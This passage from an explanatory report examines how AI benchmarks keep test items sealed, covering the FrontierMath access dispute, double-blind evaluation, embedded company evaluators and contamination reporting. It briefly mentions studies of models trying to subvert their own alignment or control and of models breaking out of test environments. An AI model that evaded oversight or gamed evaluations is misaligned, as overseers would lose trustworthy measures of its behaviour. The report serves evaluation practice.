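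ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has two hidden sets with different levels of exposure. In its competition, contestants submit programs, which the organizers run on the private set without internet access. Companies with commercial models don't share the models themselves, so the organizers send puzzles to the companies' servers. They use a separate, semi-private set for this, so a leak from it would not expose the private set.

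### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when outsiders don't know who has access. The research organization Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this role and did not have it when it announced the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. However, OpenAI could not stop Epoch from testing any model and publishing the scores.

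In its first public reply, under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems and described a holdout that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch later clarified that it was still finalizing this holdout of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would get the problems but not the solutions. The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. The objection is sound, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions would protect a safety test even less, because anyone who reads a request for help with a crime already knows the right response.

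Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the final division and OpenAI's results on each part. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems:

| Part of the benchmark | OpenAI's access | Problems | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Problems and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3 | Problems only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Problems and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | Neither | 20 | 55% |

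Neither difference is statistically significant. But the smaller part of Tiers 1–3 has only 53 problems, so the margin of error on the Tiers 1–3 difference is about ±15 points, and the comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit from access.

The Tier 4 results look more reassuring, because an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 50% of the problems that OpenAI lacked and 18% of those it could access. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this as no evidence of overfitting. But the held-out problems are probably easier, and if so, the difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from access. Testing a model from a company without access on both sets would show how much they differ in difficulty.

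Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so even the held-out problems passed through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had also tested an earlier model, o3, without Epoch's involvement. The two organizations' results differed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says this could be because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computation or a different set of problems. A report therefore has to state who ran the test and who could see it.

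### Tests that outsiders cannot check

The main objection to sealed tests is that outsiders cannot judge the quality of the items, and FrontierMath supports this objection. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. All the scores in the table above predate these corrections. Public benchmarks also contain errors, and Epoch does not blame secrecy for these, but few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found them.

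One reply is delayed release, in which the evaluator publishes the set after its last use and outsiders check the items and the hash. This allows a full inspection, but it may come after the company has released a model based on a faulty test.

Another option is to publish the generator and keep only the seed secret. Outsiders can then inspect the rules and generate sample items, and once the evaluator reveals the seed, they can reproduce the exact test. Ideally the seed comes from a public lottery held after the developers have frozen the model, so that nobody can pick a convenient seed. Angulo and colleagues recommend published generators as a remedy for direct, temporal and distributional contamination. This works for distributional contamination only if developers don't train on the generator's output. If they do, the test becomes a random hold-out, like new CoinRun levels with the coin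 in its usual place. An evaluator who wants to hold out a whole family therefore has to delay publishing its generator as well as the seed.

A trusted third party can also check a test without making it public, and technology may reduce how much trust this requires. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot with partners that include the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons. The pilot runs the evaluator's prompts on a Gemini Flash Lite model in a protected computing environment, where the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the prompts. This would prevent the exposure that occurred when Epoch typed problems into ChatGPT. However, the environment runs in Google's own cloud, so outsiders still have to trust Google's technology to some extent. It also protects the prompts whether or not the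 test is well designed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work under tighter restrictions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the model and its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

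In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. The team has access of a defined scope and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception. According to OpenAI's announcement, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,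 Sam Altman, had promised in September.

An embedded evaluator with enough access could check the seal by searching the training data for sealed items, reading the query log and counting the versions that developers tried. Transluce's review instead concerns whether the tests measure the right thing. Neither OpenAI pilot could have finished by early December.

Embedding also puts the evaluators' own tests at risk, because the company may be able to read a sealed test that they run on its equipment. A six-week visit is also too short to follow a held-out set from its draw to its retirement. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly.

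Redactions do less damage if the evaluator says whether they affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still cannot see the redacted evidence, but they know that METR saw it and how much of METR's argument is missing.

### What to report

Angulo and colleagues offer a form with four fields to accompany each published score:

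1. Strata: scores for each subgroup of test items, with sample sizes.
2. Elicitation budget: the software around the model, the computation allowed and the number of attempts.
3. Contamination controls: for each of the five types, "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
4. Regeneration: whether others can generate fresh items by a published procedure.

"Unknown" is a useful answer because evaluators often cannot inspect a company's training data, and requiring certainty would penalize honest evaluators. Evaluators give their reason on the form so that readers can distinguish what nobody outside the company could know from what the evaluator did not check. For a sealed test, evaluators should also report who chose the conditions, when they were sealed and how many versions developers tested.

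The two outside coders who applied the contamination types also recorded how much evaluators already disclose. They started with 41 documents, and none of the 38 in the final count addressed all five types. Full reporting was rare for most items:

| Item | Documents that reported it fully |
|---|---|
| Scores by subgroup | 39% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% |
| Regeneration | 11% |
| Controls on direct contamination | 5% |
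| Controls on acquired contamination | 5% |

System cards disclosed the least. The coders looked at the first capability score in each document, so the figures do not describe safety results directly.

The coders also agreed poorly with each other. Their agreement on the eight coded items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One coder who recoded some documents scored 0.84 against their own earlier codes. The low scores are partly due to how the statistic works. On derivative contamination, the coders gave the same code to 79% of documents and still scored 0.00, because almost every code was "absent" and chance alone would produce that much agreement. The disagreement was more serious on subgroup scores, where the codes matched in only 45% of documents, and on acquired contamination, where they matched in 55%.

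Filling in the form should be easier than coding somebody else's document, but Angulo and colleagues have not tested this. Evaluators can easily claim too much, as Angulo and colleagues do in their own example. They list acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown", since nobody had monitored whether the model broke out of its environment. The form also relies on self-reporting, so evaluators can still enter false claims, although missing ones will be visible.

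### Retiring a set

Evaluators should decide in advance when to retire a held-out set. The driving institute could retire its 60 families when the query budget runs out, when a developer sees any of the conditions, or when agents start to behave differently in the test than in ordinary drives. The retired families then become development conditions, so engineers can study the failures and use them as regression tests.

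Scores on a new set can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Suppose last year's agent failed in 2% of drives in the old set, and this year's agent fails in 1% of drives in the new one. This year's agent may be safer, or the new set may be easier. The institute can find out by running last year's agent on the new set too.

Replacement sets take the least work if the institute reserves them at the start. Of its 200 off-limits families, 140 remain after the first draw, enough for two more sets of 60. Once those are used, it has to write a longer catalogue.
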